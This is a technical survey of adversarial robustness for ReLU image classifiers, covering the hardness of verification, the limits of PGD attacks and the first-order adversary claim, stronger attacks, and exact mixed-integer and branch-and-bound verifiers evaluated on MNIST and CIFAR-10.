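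A cleverer method can skip many of these patterns, but probably not on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which short evidence can quickly confirm a "yes". An adversarial example is such evidence for the question "does this ball contain an error?" A question is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

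The argument converts a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form like "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three terms, the network computes

$$1 - r\bigl(1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr)$$

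which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results. The sum equals the number of clauses only when a single assignment satisfies them all. A program that could quickly decide whether the network can ever produce that sum could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

The inputs of a real network can also take values such as 0.5, so the construction needs extra ReLU units to rule these out. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in this step and in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. They repaired both and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

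Katz and colleagues considered general conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an ℓ∞ ball contains an adversarial example is NP-complete. Deciding whether it contains none is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is always short enough to check quickly, but under another widely held assumption (NP ≠ coNP), some robust networks have no similarly short proof of robustness.

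Approximating the minimum distortion is also hard. Weng and colleagues studied it under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always certify a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum, where n is the number of neurons (for 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9). *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that computing the highest loss in the allowed region is NP-hard for a large class of ReLU networks, so a fast attack guaranteed to find the global maximum on all of them is very unlikely to exist.

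If the numbers of steps and restarts grow at most polynomially, PGD runs in polynomial time and must therefore miss errors on some networks, assuming P ≠ NP (or a slightly stronger assumption, since PGD uses random starting points). The theorem doesn't identify these networks, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely training is to produce them. They leave the average case open. On small trained networks, they found that the best result from seven attacks overestimated the minimum distortion by less than 5% on average, which suggests that those networks are far from the worst case.

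Katz and colleagues also found the problem easier in practice than in theory. They tested 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Their program could ignore many of the units, but it still slowed sharply as the ball grew. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. These networks have five inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST image.

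### Errors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer could produce a hard case on purpose, under standard cryptographic assumptions, which NP-completeness alone does not show. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could instead supply a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no polynomial-time test, present or future, could distinguish it from the robust one.

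If the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, the theorem holds for every training method and requires only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. If the tester also has the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result only for two particular kinds of network with one hidden layer, under stronger assumptions.

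A gradient attack needs the network's weights, not just its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a result for testers who have the weights. Such a tester may notice that the trainer has altered the network, but cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. If the original was robust, no gradient attack with a feasible number of restarts will find an error.

The theorem also limits efficient verifiers. A verifier that could prove robustness for many of the honest classifiers would distinguish them from the dishonest ones, which have no valid proof. If the two are indistinguishable even with access to the weights, an efficient verifier must leave nearly all the honest ones undecided. This limit does not apply to a training method whose networks come with a quickly checkable proof of robustness, since a non-robust copy could not have such a proof.

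Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish these deliberate errors from adversarial examples that arise naturally in training, and their theorem gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces errors this well hidden. They also analyse a remedy that works without finding the errors, which is to average the classifier's output over random noise around the input. This limits how fast the output can change, whatever the original network. The guarantee holds only for perturbations well below the size of the noise, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

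## Loss-surface measurements and the first-order adversary claim

The hardness proofs leave open whether ordinary training produces networks on which gradient searches fail badly. Mądry and colleagues examined trained networks by running PGD from a very large number of starting points and comparing where the runs ended. They concluded that no other gradient-based attack was likely to do much better.

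### A hundred thousand starts per picture

Their argument begins with a training goal that would guarantee robustness if anyone could reach it. They want to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(x', y)\right]$$

which is the average, over all pictures, of the highest loss anywhere in the ball. A network that errs has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so if the highest loss in a ball is below that, no attack of any kind can succeed there. But nobody can compute the highest loss exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues used PGD's result in its place, and the guarantee then depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum.

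*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each one, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range with no outliers, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained to resist PGD.

The end points, however, were about as far apart as one would expect two random points in the ball to be. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle. PGD had therefore found many separate maxima of similar height.

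This is better evidence than a count of failed restarts. If a much higher maximum had a basin of any reasonable size, some of the 100,000 runs should have ended there and been visible as outliers. Changing the loss did not help the attacker either. On the MNIST network, accuracy was 94.0% after 40 steps of PGD on the margin and 93.2% after 40 steps on cross-entropy.

### The claim and its weak step

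From these results Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only the gradients of the loss would find significantly better maxima than PGD, which they called a "universal" first-order adversary. They argued that a network trained to resist PGD should resist a range of attacks that includes all then-current approaches. They compared the restriction to gradients with the one used in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker limited to polynomial time can break it. Their restriction is on the kind of information the attacker uses, and they considered it realistic because nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients.

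The comparison with cryptography is loose because cryptographers usually prove that breaking a system would require solving a particular problem they believe to be hard, whereas Mądry and colleagues have no such proof linking the failure of PGD to the failure of other attacks. Limiting attackers to first-order information also rules out very little, since an attacker with unlimited time could evaluate the network on an extremely fine grid over the whole ball, using only its outputs. The conjecture therefore has to be about which attacks are computationally feasible, and a better feasible attack could refute it.

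Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated maxima with much higher losses, and suggested only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. In a talk on the same work, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry said that the similar losses suggest the maxima are close to the global one, but that there might be much better ones that first-order methods can't easily find. Some later descriptions omit this caveat. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits Mądry and colleagues with arguing that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation in the ball.

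The weak step is inferring from the agreement among the maxima that no much higher maximum exists. All 100,000 end points for an image came from the same procedure, so none of them will be in a region that the procedure doesn't reach.

The ten-number example from the discussion of restarts has this problem. Outside its notch, the margin is 1 − 0.5d, where d is the largest distance of any of the ten numbers from 0.9. PGD lowers the margin by moving whichever number is furthest from 0.9 down to −1, where the margin is 0.05. Different runs move different numbers and leave the other nine where they started, so the end points are spread across the ball. If two runs move different numbers to −1, the margin is higher and the loss lower at the midpoint between their end points than at either end point.

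Running PGD on this function 100,000 times would almost certainly reveal well-separated maxima of equal height and no outliers, even though the notch contains an error.

### The interval attack

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, tested the conjecture on trained networks. They chose the direction of their interval attack using a region around the current image, rather than the gradient at one point.

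1. Take a small box around the current picture and compute bounds on the network's output over the entire box. (Verifiers use the same kind of bound to prove robustness.)
2. If the bounds prove that the box contains no error, enlarge it and try again, up to half the radius of the perturbation ball.
3. Move the picture in the direction given by the slope of the bounds, and clip the result to the ball.
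4. After a fixed number of such moves, run ordinary PGD from the point reached.

The bounds on each unit are two parallel lines, one above its output and one below. For a ReLU unit whose input z runs from −1 to 3, the lines 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75 enclose the output. Their slope is 0.75 because the unit is active over three quarters of that range. The ordinary gradient at z = −0.5 is zero, so it does not show that the unit can become active.

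In the one-dimensional example, PGD from t = 0.8 follows a slope of 0.5 to the left and misses the notch. Bounds over the box from 0.7 to 0.9 include part of the notch, and the slope of the bounds there is −9.5, so the interval attack moves right, towards the error. With small enough steps, it reaches the error from starting points between roughly 0.39 and 1, which make up about 31% of the ball, compared with 7.5% for the gradient search. But from t = 0, the largest box allowed runs only from −0.5 to 0.5, where the slope is still 0.5, so the interval attack moves left and misses the error, as PGD does.

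Wang and colleagues repeated the 100,000-start experiment on two MNIST images. PGD found no errors from any start, and its final losses were concentrated between 0 and 1, much like what Mądry and colleagues had seen. The interval attack found over 50,000 errors from the same number of starts. Its last stage is the same PGD, so PGD could reach these errors from suitable starting points, but random sampling had not produced any such points.

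Two pictures are enough to refute the inference from similar losses, but they can't show how often it fails, because Wang and colleagues picked them from the pictures on which PGD failed and the interval attack succeeded. The success rates on 1,024 randomly chosen test pictures better indicate how often it fails. All three networks had been adversarially trained with PGD, and ε was 0.3.

| Network | PGD | PGD-style attack on the margin | Interval attack |
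|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 512 units | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Five hidden layers of 2,048 units | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional network from *mnist challenge* | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% |

On the first two networks, each attack had the same running time. The interval attack made 20 moves, while PGD made about 7,200 steps on the smaller network and 42,000 on the larger. Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 47% over PGD, but their figure for the second network appears to be the gain over the attack on the margin. The gain over PGD on that network is 29%, which lowers the average to about 45%.

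The interval attack's gain over PGD on the third network depends heavily on how well PGD is run. On the *mnist challenge* leaderboard, the interval attack left 88.42% accuracy, while 100-step PGD with 50 restarts left 89.62%. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 in the table above.

Wang and colleagues call their interval attack first-order and conclude that PGD is not the ultimate first-order attack. A supporter of the conjecture could object that the interval attack needs the network's weights to compute its bounds, whereas a first-order attack uses only outputs and gradients at the points it visits. The objection is fair by definition but makes little difference in practice, because anyone who can compute gradients through a network normally has its weights.

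This dispute does not affect other entries on the leaderboard. PGD with a different way of choosing its starting points lowered accuracy to 88.13%. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered it to 88.25%. The best entry, from August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%, causing errors on 162 more of the 10,000 test pictures than PGD with 50 restarts. These gains are small, and the original conjecture held up fairly well in this ball against four years of outside attempts.

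Mądry and colleagues had hoped to obtain robustness by training against the strongest available attack. Wang and colleagues tried this on a small MNIST network, using their own attack. Training took about 15.5 hours to reach 80% accuracy under attack, 47 times as long as with PGD.

### Searching one linear region at a time

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, built an attack that searches the linear regions of a ReLU network. The pattern of active units is constant within each region. If a region contains an error, finding the nearest one within it is a convex problem that a standard solver can solve exactly. The attack checks only a random sample of the regions.

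The attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, which may lie well outside the ball of interest. It then draws random points near the closest error found so far, solves the problem exactly in each point's region, and keeps any error that lies closer to the original image. Unlike a gradient search from the original image, this attack always has an error to start from and tries to find a closer one.

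On two small MNIST networks, the attack found the minimum distortion, as computed by an exact solver, for all 50 images tested. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, overestimated this minimum by an average of 2.7% on one network and 6.9% on the other, and by about 45% in the worst cases.

The new attack could also get stuck. On a larger network, Croce and Hein reran it on the 79 images where Carlini–Wagner had beaten it by more than 5%, starting from its own best results. After six more runs, it did better than Carlini–Wagner on 24 of them, and the average distortion was still falling.

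Croce and colleagues made the search about a thousand times faster and applied it to networks with up to 2.8 million units. To get starting points, they took training pictures of other classes and moved each one in a straight line towards the test picture until it reached the edge of the wrong class. For MNIST, they used five starting points per picture and searched up to 500 regions from each.

Their most striking result is for the same *mnist challenge* network, but with perturbations measured by the ℓ2 norm. The table gives the network's accuracy on 500 test images.

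| ℓ2 radius | PGD, one run | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

At radius 2.0, PGD with 10,000 restarts missed an error on at least 252 of the 500 pictures. Combining several attacks had also missed errors. Croce and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the best of 11 attacks on each picture still left 35% accuracy at radius 1.5.

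Mądry and colleagues had also tested their MNIST network with PGD under the ℓ2 norm and reported quite good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5. The linear-region attack reduced the challenge network's accuracy to 0% at a radius of 3.0. Its robust accuracy at 4.5 is therefore also 0%, because the larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one.

The filters this network learned through adversarial training may explain why PGD did so badly. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of these applied a threshold to the brightness of single pixels. Below the threshold, a filter's output and gradient are both zero.

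When no pixel can change by more than 0.3, many dark pixels cannot cross the threshold, so the filters give real protection. An ℓ2 ball of radius 2 allows four pixels to change from black to white. PGD has no gradient to use in choosing which dark pixels to brighten, and a random start at distance 2 shifts a typical pixel by only about 0.07, usually too little to cross a threshold. If this explanation is right, the training improved robustness under the ℓ∞ norm and masked the gradients under ℓ2.

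PGD often did about as well on other networks. On an MNIST network trained against ℓ2 attacks, PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.6% at radius 2.5, while the linear-region attack reduced it only to 41.6%. On large CIFAR-10 networks, PGD with 1,000 restarts came within three percentage points of the linear-region attack at every radius, though the test used only 100 images. For 500 images on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Croce and colleagues' linear-region attack took 150 hours, compared with about 18 hours for PGD with 10,000 restarts at a single radius.

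### Loss curves and plots

Mądry and colleagues also plotted the loss during 20 PGD runs from different starts, and it leveled off quickly each time. Such a curve shows the progress of an attack, so a slow, smooth rise does not establish robustness.

Durgule (2026) examined that reading in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. He trained two copies of a small network on PGD examples, one at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 0.2, and recorded 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 pictures for each. The average loss curves were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. But when he attacked both networks at ε = 0.2 with three restarts, one kept 8.35% accuracy and the other 68.24%.

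The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks had similar curves and kept similar accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%). The experiment still shows that a loss curve measured in one ball is a poor guide to robustness in a larger one.

Durgule also measured how closely the directions of successive gradients matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2, although the latter was much more robust at the larger perturbation size. Erratic gradients are therefore not reliable evidence of a weak network, at least on this small test.

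The number of steps PGD took to cause its first error separated the networks better than the other measures did. This is unsurprising, since the step count is a more detailed record of whether PGD succeeded. If PGD causes no error on a picture in all 20 steps, it may still have missed one, and Durgule did not run a stronger attack or an exact solver to check.

Plots of the loss surface have a similar limitation. A typical plot shows the loss along only one or two directions in image space. Mądry and colleagues plotted it along straight lines from five CIFAR-10 images to the examples that FGSM and PGD had found. Near the original image, the loss sometimes rose faster towards the FGSM example, but by the edge of the ball it was always higher towards the PGD examples. The plots therefore show why a single-step attack can be misleading.

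A plot can also show that the loss surface around a picture is flat or jagged, in which case gradients there may be useless. If the plotted line crosses an error, that proves the model is not robust around that picture.

A smooth plot is much weaker evidence. A two-dimensional plot for an MNIST picture leaves 782 independent directions unexplored. In the ten-number example, there are 45 ways to choose two numbers to vary while the other eight stay at 0, and all 45 plots miss the notch, which requires all ten numbers to be within 0.05 of 0.9. A plot along the line where all ten numbers are equal would show the error, but nobody would have a reason to choose that line without already suspecting where the error was. Plots that run towards examples found by PGD are also unlikely to show a region that PGD never reaches, because PGD has chosen their directions.

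### What is left of the claim

The measurements still support a practical version of the claim. When a network is trained against PGD and tested under the same norm and ε, PGD with many restarts can come close to the best result obtained since. The clearest case is the *mnist challenge* network, where PGD with 50 restarts came within 1.62 points of the best entry. The gap is not this small for all networks. On the two fully connected networks that Wang and colleagues tested, the interval attack gained 10 and 17 points over PGD in the same running time.

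More recent attacks also tend to produce similar results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy known from any attack. For several of the leading CIFAR-10 entries, the two figures are identical or differ by 0.02 points. But one entry's accuracy falls from 72.08% to 68.94% under a version of Auto-PGD that uses an approximate derivative for one of the network's operations.

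The stronger claim, that similar maxima show PGD is close to the true worst case, is wrong. Wang and colleagues reproduced the concentrated losses on images where the same PGD found errors tens of thousands of times when given better starting points. The agreement on RobustBench calls for the same caution, because AutoAttack and the attacks that confirm its figures may miss the same errors. Counting those errors requires knowing the right answer for each image independently of any attack.

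## What exact solutions on small networks revealed

A complete verifier can find the right answer for each image without relying on an attack, if the network is small enough for the verifier to finish. Researchers have used these verifiers to measure how much gradient attacks overestimate minimum distortion and how many errors PGD misses.

### Writing a network as a mixed-integer program

A linear-programming solver finds the lowest value of a linear expression subject to a list of linear inequalities. It can't get stuck at a local minimum, because every local minimum of a linear program is also a global minimum. A ReLU network is not linear, but each of its units is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged.

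Tjeng and colleagues give each unit a variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Because these variables must be whole numbers, the result is a mixed-integer linear program. Let z be the unit's input and y its output, and suppose that z stays between l and u for every picture in the ball, with l below zero and u above it. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

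If a = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force y to be zero, so y ≥ z holds only when z is zero or less. If a = 1, y ≥ z and y ≤ z force y to equal z, so y ≥ 0 holds only when z is zero or more.

The rest of the network is already linear, since each layer only adds up weighted outputs of the layer before. The ball adds two inequalities per pixel. The problem is then whether any picture satisfying all these constraints has a margin of zero or less.

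The one-dimensional notch from earlier needs three of these on/off variables, one for each ReLU in its formula. The first ReLU has the input t − 0.85, so l = −1.85 and u = 0.15. A fourth unit can compute the straight line 1 + 0.5t, but it is on throughout the ball, so it needs no variable. Only four of the three variables' eight combined settings can occur, one for each linear piece of the margin.

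### Branching until every case is covered

With hundreds of variables, there are too many settings to check separately. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them by first letting each variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which describes a relaxed version of the network like those that incomplete verifiers analyse. If the relaxed network's lowest margin is positive, the ball contains no error. Otherwise, the solver runs the real network at the point where the relaxed margin was lowest, and the search ends if the network makes an error there.

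If the network classifies that point correctly, the negative margin does not prove an error. The program then picks a unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit off and one with it on. Every picture in the ball falls into at least one of them. The program treats each case the same way, splitting it again if necessary. Once it has fixed every unit in a case, the linear program for that case is exact, so the search must eventually end with a proof of robustness or a misclassified picture.

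In the notch example, the relaxed problem has its lowest margin, −6.15, at t = 0.9. The real margin there is −0.55, so the program finds the error without branching. A gradient search from a random start missed it 92.5% of the time.

Making the notch half as deep, by replacing the 40 in the formula with 20, removes the error. The lowest real margin is now 0.45, at t = 0.9, but the relaxed problem still gives −2.35 there. Splitting on the first ReLU settles the matter:

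- If it is off, t is at most 0.85, the other two are off as well, and the margin 1 + 0.5t never falls below 0.5.
- If it is on, t lies between 0.85 and 1. The program recalculates l and u for the other two units over this short interval, and the lowest relaxed margin rises to about 0.12.

Both values are positive, so a single split proves that the ball contains no error. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that earlier verification methods are special cases of this scheme.

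How long the search takes depends heavily on the limits l and u. If they show that a unit stays on, or stays off, throughout the ball, that unit needs no variable. One network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 4,804 units, but on average only about 121 of them could switch within a ball of radius 0.1. The solver needed no branching on more than 95% of the test pictures and took an average of 3.5 seconds per picture. When the researchers replaced l and u with a single looser limit in both directions, the average rose to about 77 minutes.

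### Attack distances and proven minima

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used an exact method to check the Carlini–Wagner attack. They trained a small MNIST network with 24 hidden units in each layer and fewer than 100 in total, then trained a second version on PGD examples. For each of ten test images, they targeted each of the nine wrong digits and measured distance under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms. This made 90 searches for each combination of network and norm.

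Each search began with the example that the Carlini–Wagner attack had found. Reluplex, the complete verifier built by Katz and colleagues, then either found an error of the chosen kind within a given shorter distance or proved that none existed. Repeated checks narrowed the range between the longest distance proved safe and the shortest distance with a known error, locating the minimum to within 0.001. The table gives averages over the searches that finished.

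| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Carlini–Wagner distance | Proven minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Trained on PGD examples | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Trained on PGD examples | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Reluplex ran out of time on 171 of the 360 searches. For these, Carlini and colleagues kept the shortest distance found, which may be longer than the true minimum. Including them reduces the average improvement for the standard network under ℓ∞ from 11.6% to 6.0%, but this is not evidence that the attack did better on the unfinished cases. The attack's average ℓ∞ distance on the standard network was 0.042 for the finished searches and about 0.078 for the unfinished ones, so the proofs mostly cover images with an adversarial example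 nearby.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack is close to optimal, and that this supports the claim by Mądry and colleagues that first-order attacks are "universal". This is fair on average, but in many individual cases the nearest error was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. When the attack did badly for one target digit, it often did badly for others too.

In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest error. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards that error, gradient descent went on to reach it. Moving the image in a random direction first did not help much, so they needed to know where the error was to choose a useful starting point.

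At a fixed ε, an attack that overestimates the distance to the nearest error by 12% may or may not give a tester the wrong result, depending on the picture. Suppose the nearest error is at distance 0.193 and the attack finds one at 0.211, as in the averages for the network trained on PGD examples. At ε = 0.2 the attack fails although the ball contains an error, while at ε = 0.15 or 0.25 its result is correct. If the overestimate were always 12%, the result would be wrong only for pictures whose minimum distortion lies between about 0.89ε and ε, so the overall error in robust accuracy would depend on how many pictures fall in that range.

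The exact distances also provide good evidence that adversarial training increased robustness. Reluplex completed 35 of the ℓ∞ searches on both the original and the adversarially trained network, and in these the average minimum distortion rose from 0.039 to 0.165. The attack overestimated the minimum by about the same amount before training (12%) and after (11%), so training had not merely hidden errors from the attack. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the nearest error was closer after training, by 12.8% on average.

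### PGD against exact error

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact results for five networks on all 10,000 MNIST test images. Four of the networks have two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 units. Each was trained for a different ε with a method that minimises a provable upper bound on the loss over the ball. Kolter and Wong had already published the network trained for ε = 0.1. The fifth network, trained on PGD examples, has two hidden layers of 200 units.

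For all five, the solver returned a proof or an adversarial example for every picture. In the last column of the table, a vulnerable picture is one that the network classifies correctly even though it misclassifies some point in the ball around it.

| Network | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Pictures missed by PGD | Share of vulnerable pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
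| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 27 | 11% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 114 | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 309 | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 976 | 43% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 71 | 12% |

The difference in overall error at ε = 0.1 looks negligible because most pictures are either robust or already misclassified. The rest are classified correctly but have an adversarial example within ε, and PGD failed to find one for about one in nine of them. At ε = 0.4 it failed for more than two in five, and a tester using PGD alone would have reported 60.78% robust accuracy when the true figure was 51.02%.

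The solver also found an adversarial example for every picture on which PGD had found one, as it should.

Tjeng and colleagues do not state how many steps or restarts they used for the PGD figures, and more of either might have narrowed the gap. The four convolutional networks also have different weights, so the rising share of misses may not be due to ε alone. The network for ε = 0.4 misclassifies more than a quarter of the unperturbed pictures, which makes it unlikely to be used in practice.

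On a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, the solver could not determine the exact error rate. At ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 11.51% of the pictures. The solver found them on 14.36% and reached its 20-minute limit on another 16.45%, so the true error rate lay between 14.36% and 30.81%. Another verifier had already proved robustness for 372 of the undecided pictures, which lowers the upper bound to 27.09%. PGD therefore missed errors on between 285 and 1,558 pictures.

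### Misses near the edge of the ball

To see which errors PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images for the four convolutional networks into bins 0.01 wide by exact minimum distortion. They calculated how often PGD succeeded in each bin from a single random start.

PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest error was close to the original picture. Its success rate fell as the distance to that error, the minimum distortion, grew, and dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues had expected this. The closer the nearest error is to the centre of the ball, the more of the ball errors are likely to occupy, and the more starting points should lead to one. When the nearest error is just inside the edge, the ball may contain only a small corner of the region where the network is wrong.

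This is a tendency, and a narrow notch near the centre would be an exception. Distance also does not fully explain the results. For errors at the same distance, well inside both balls, PGD did better on a network trained for a small ε than on one trained for a larger ε. Both the network and the ball size differed, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference in performance.

The pattern fits the 12% overestimate in the Carlini–Wagner results, which also causes misses just inside the edge. It also makes a test at the training radius less reliable. A defence that moves many errors from the middle of the ball to just inside its edge gains little true robust accuracy at that ε but can gain a lot of empirical robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately train a network this way, so that it appears robust to PGD but is still vulnerable within the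 same radius.

### An eight that ten restarts did not break

PGD from a single starting point is a weak attack, but stronger versions can also miss adversarial examples. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an MNIST image of an 8 and a small convolutional network that seemed robust. PGD at ε = 0.1, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no image that the network misclassified. An exhaustive search of the same ε-ball found one that the network classified as a 2.

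The attack had taken 2,000 steps, but its ten failed restarts rule out, at 95% confidence, only a basin that covers more than about a quarter of the ball. A tester would have counted this 8 as robust on fairly weak evidence.

PGD might have found the misclassification as a 2 if it had been run separately for each wrong digit, but in most of their experiments Gowal and colleagues ran the attack without a target digit. A tester would have had no reason to think separate runs were necessary, since the network seemed robust and the attack was already stronger than many that researchers used at the time.

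Gowal and colleagues chose this picture as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such misses occur. Their results for whole test sets, which used the same 200 steps and ten restarts, are more useful. They counted a picture as an error if neither their exact solver nor a simpler backup method settled it in time, so the differences below are the most that PGD can have missed.

| MNIST network | ε | Error under PGD | Error if undecided pictures count | Most pictures PGD can have missed |
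|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a linear-programming bound | 0.3 | 26.16% | 26.92% | 76 |
| Trained on interval bounds | 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 193 |
| Trained on interval bounds | 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 454 |

The training method in the first row is closely related to the one used to train Tjeng and colleagues' four convolutional networks. At ε = 0.3, PGD missed 21% of the vulnerable pictures on their network, but at most 6% on Gowal and colleagues' network. The networks are not identical, but this suggests that a better-run PGD would have found much of what Tjeng and colleagues' version missed.

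For the networks in the other two rows, PGD may have missed up to about a third of the vulnerable pictures, though some of the gap could come from pictures the solver left undecided. Gowal and colleagues trained these networks by calculating the range of values each unit can take over the ball and penalising the worst outcome those ranges allow.

### Attacks that search activation patterns

An exact solver has to look for errors and also rule out every part of the ball that contains none, while an attacker only has to look for errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this difference to build BaB-Attack, which they present in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. It searches over which units are on or off, whereas PGD searches over pixel values.

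BaB-Attack starts with a pool of promising pictures from attacks that need little computation. It uses fast bounds, computed on graphics processors, to decide which branches to explore, and borrows two shortcuts from integer programming. Diving fixes many units in quick succession to reach a complete pattern early. Large neighbourhood search keeps most of a promising pattern fixed and searches over the remaining units. Because these shortcuts leave parts of the ball unexplored, a failed BaB-Attack run, like a failed PGD run, does not prove robustness.

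Zhang and colleagues studied images whose robustness nobody could determine, which exist even for small networks that verifiers usually handle well. In an accompanying talk, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang counted an image as hard if no verifier could prove it robust and it had survived both AutoAttack and PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps each, up to half a million PGD steps in total. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples where pixel-space attacks had failed, and it was faster and more successful than a general-purpose mixed-integer solver.

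By the earlier calculation, 500 failed restarts imply, with 95% confidence, that the basin fills at most about 0.6% of the ball. BaB-Attack therefore found errors that PGD would be very unlikely to reach with any ordinary number of random restarts. However, Zhang and colleagues selected these images because PGD had failed on them, so their results can't be used to estimate PGD's failure rate on a whole test set.

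More recent work also directs exact searches towards likely errors. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the order in which a verifier searches its branches. Its program, ABONN, prioritizes branches whose bounds are still strongly negative after many splits, since these are more likely to contain a real error. It also spends some time searching other branches, in case the bounds are misleading.

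ABONN can stop as soon as it finds an error, and can still complete the proof if none exists. On 552 verification problems, it was up to 15.2 times as fast as the comparison verifiers on MNIST and up to 24.7 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

*FocusBranch* (2026) applies branch and bound to the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels an attacker changes. For several example pictures, it proves that no change within the allowed number of pixels causes an error. An exact solver then finds an error when one more pixel may be changed, and running the network confirms it. The minimum distortion for these pictures is therefore known exactly.

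### Small networks and networks trained for verification

All this evidence comes from networks that a solver could handle, and these may not be typical. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that branching works well on smaller networks where few units can switch within the ball. On larger networks, or networks not trained for verification, each split achieves less and the method becomes increasingly ineffective.

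Two networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested at ε = 0.1, each with 4,804 units, show how much the training method affects exact verification. In the network trained with provable bounds, an average of about 121 units could switch between active and inactive, and the solver determined whether an adversarial example existed for every picture. In the network trained on PGD examples, about 546 units could switch, the solver took nearly 40 times as long per picture on average, and it could only place the true error between 4.21% and 7.21%. The PGD attack had found an error of 4.10% on this second network, so it missed at least 11 pictures and possibly as many as 311.

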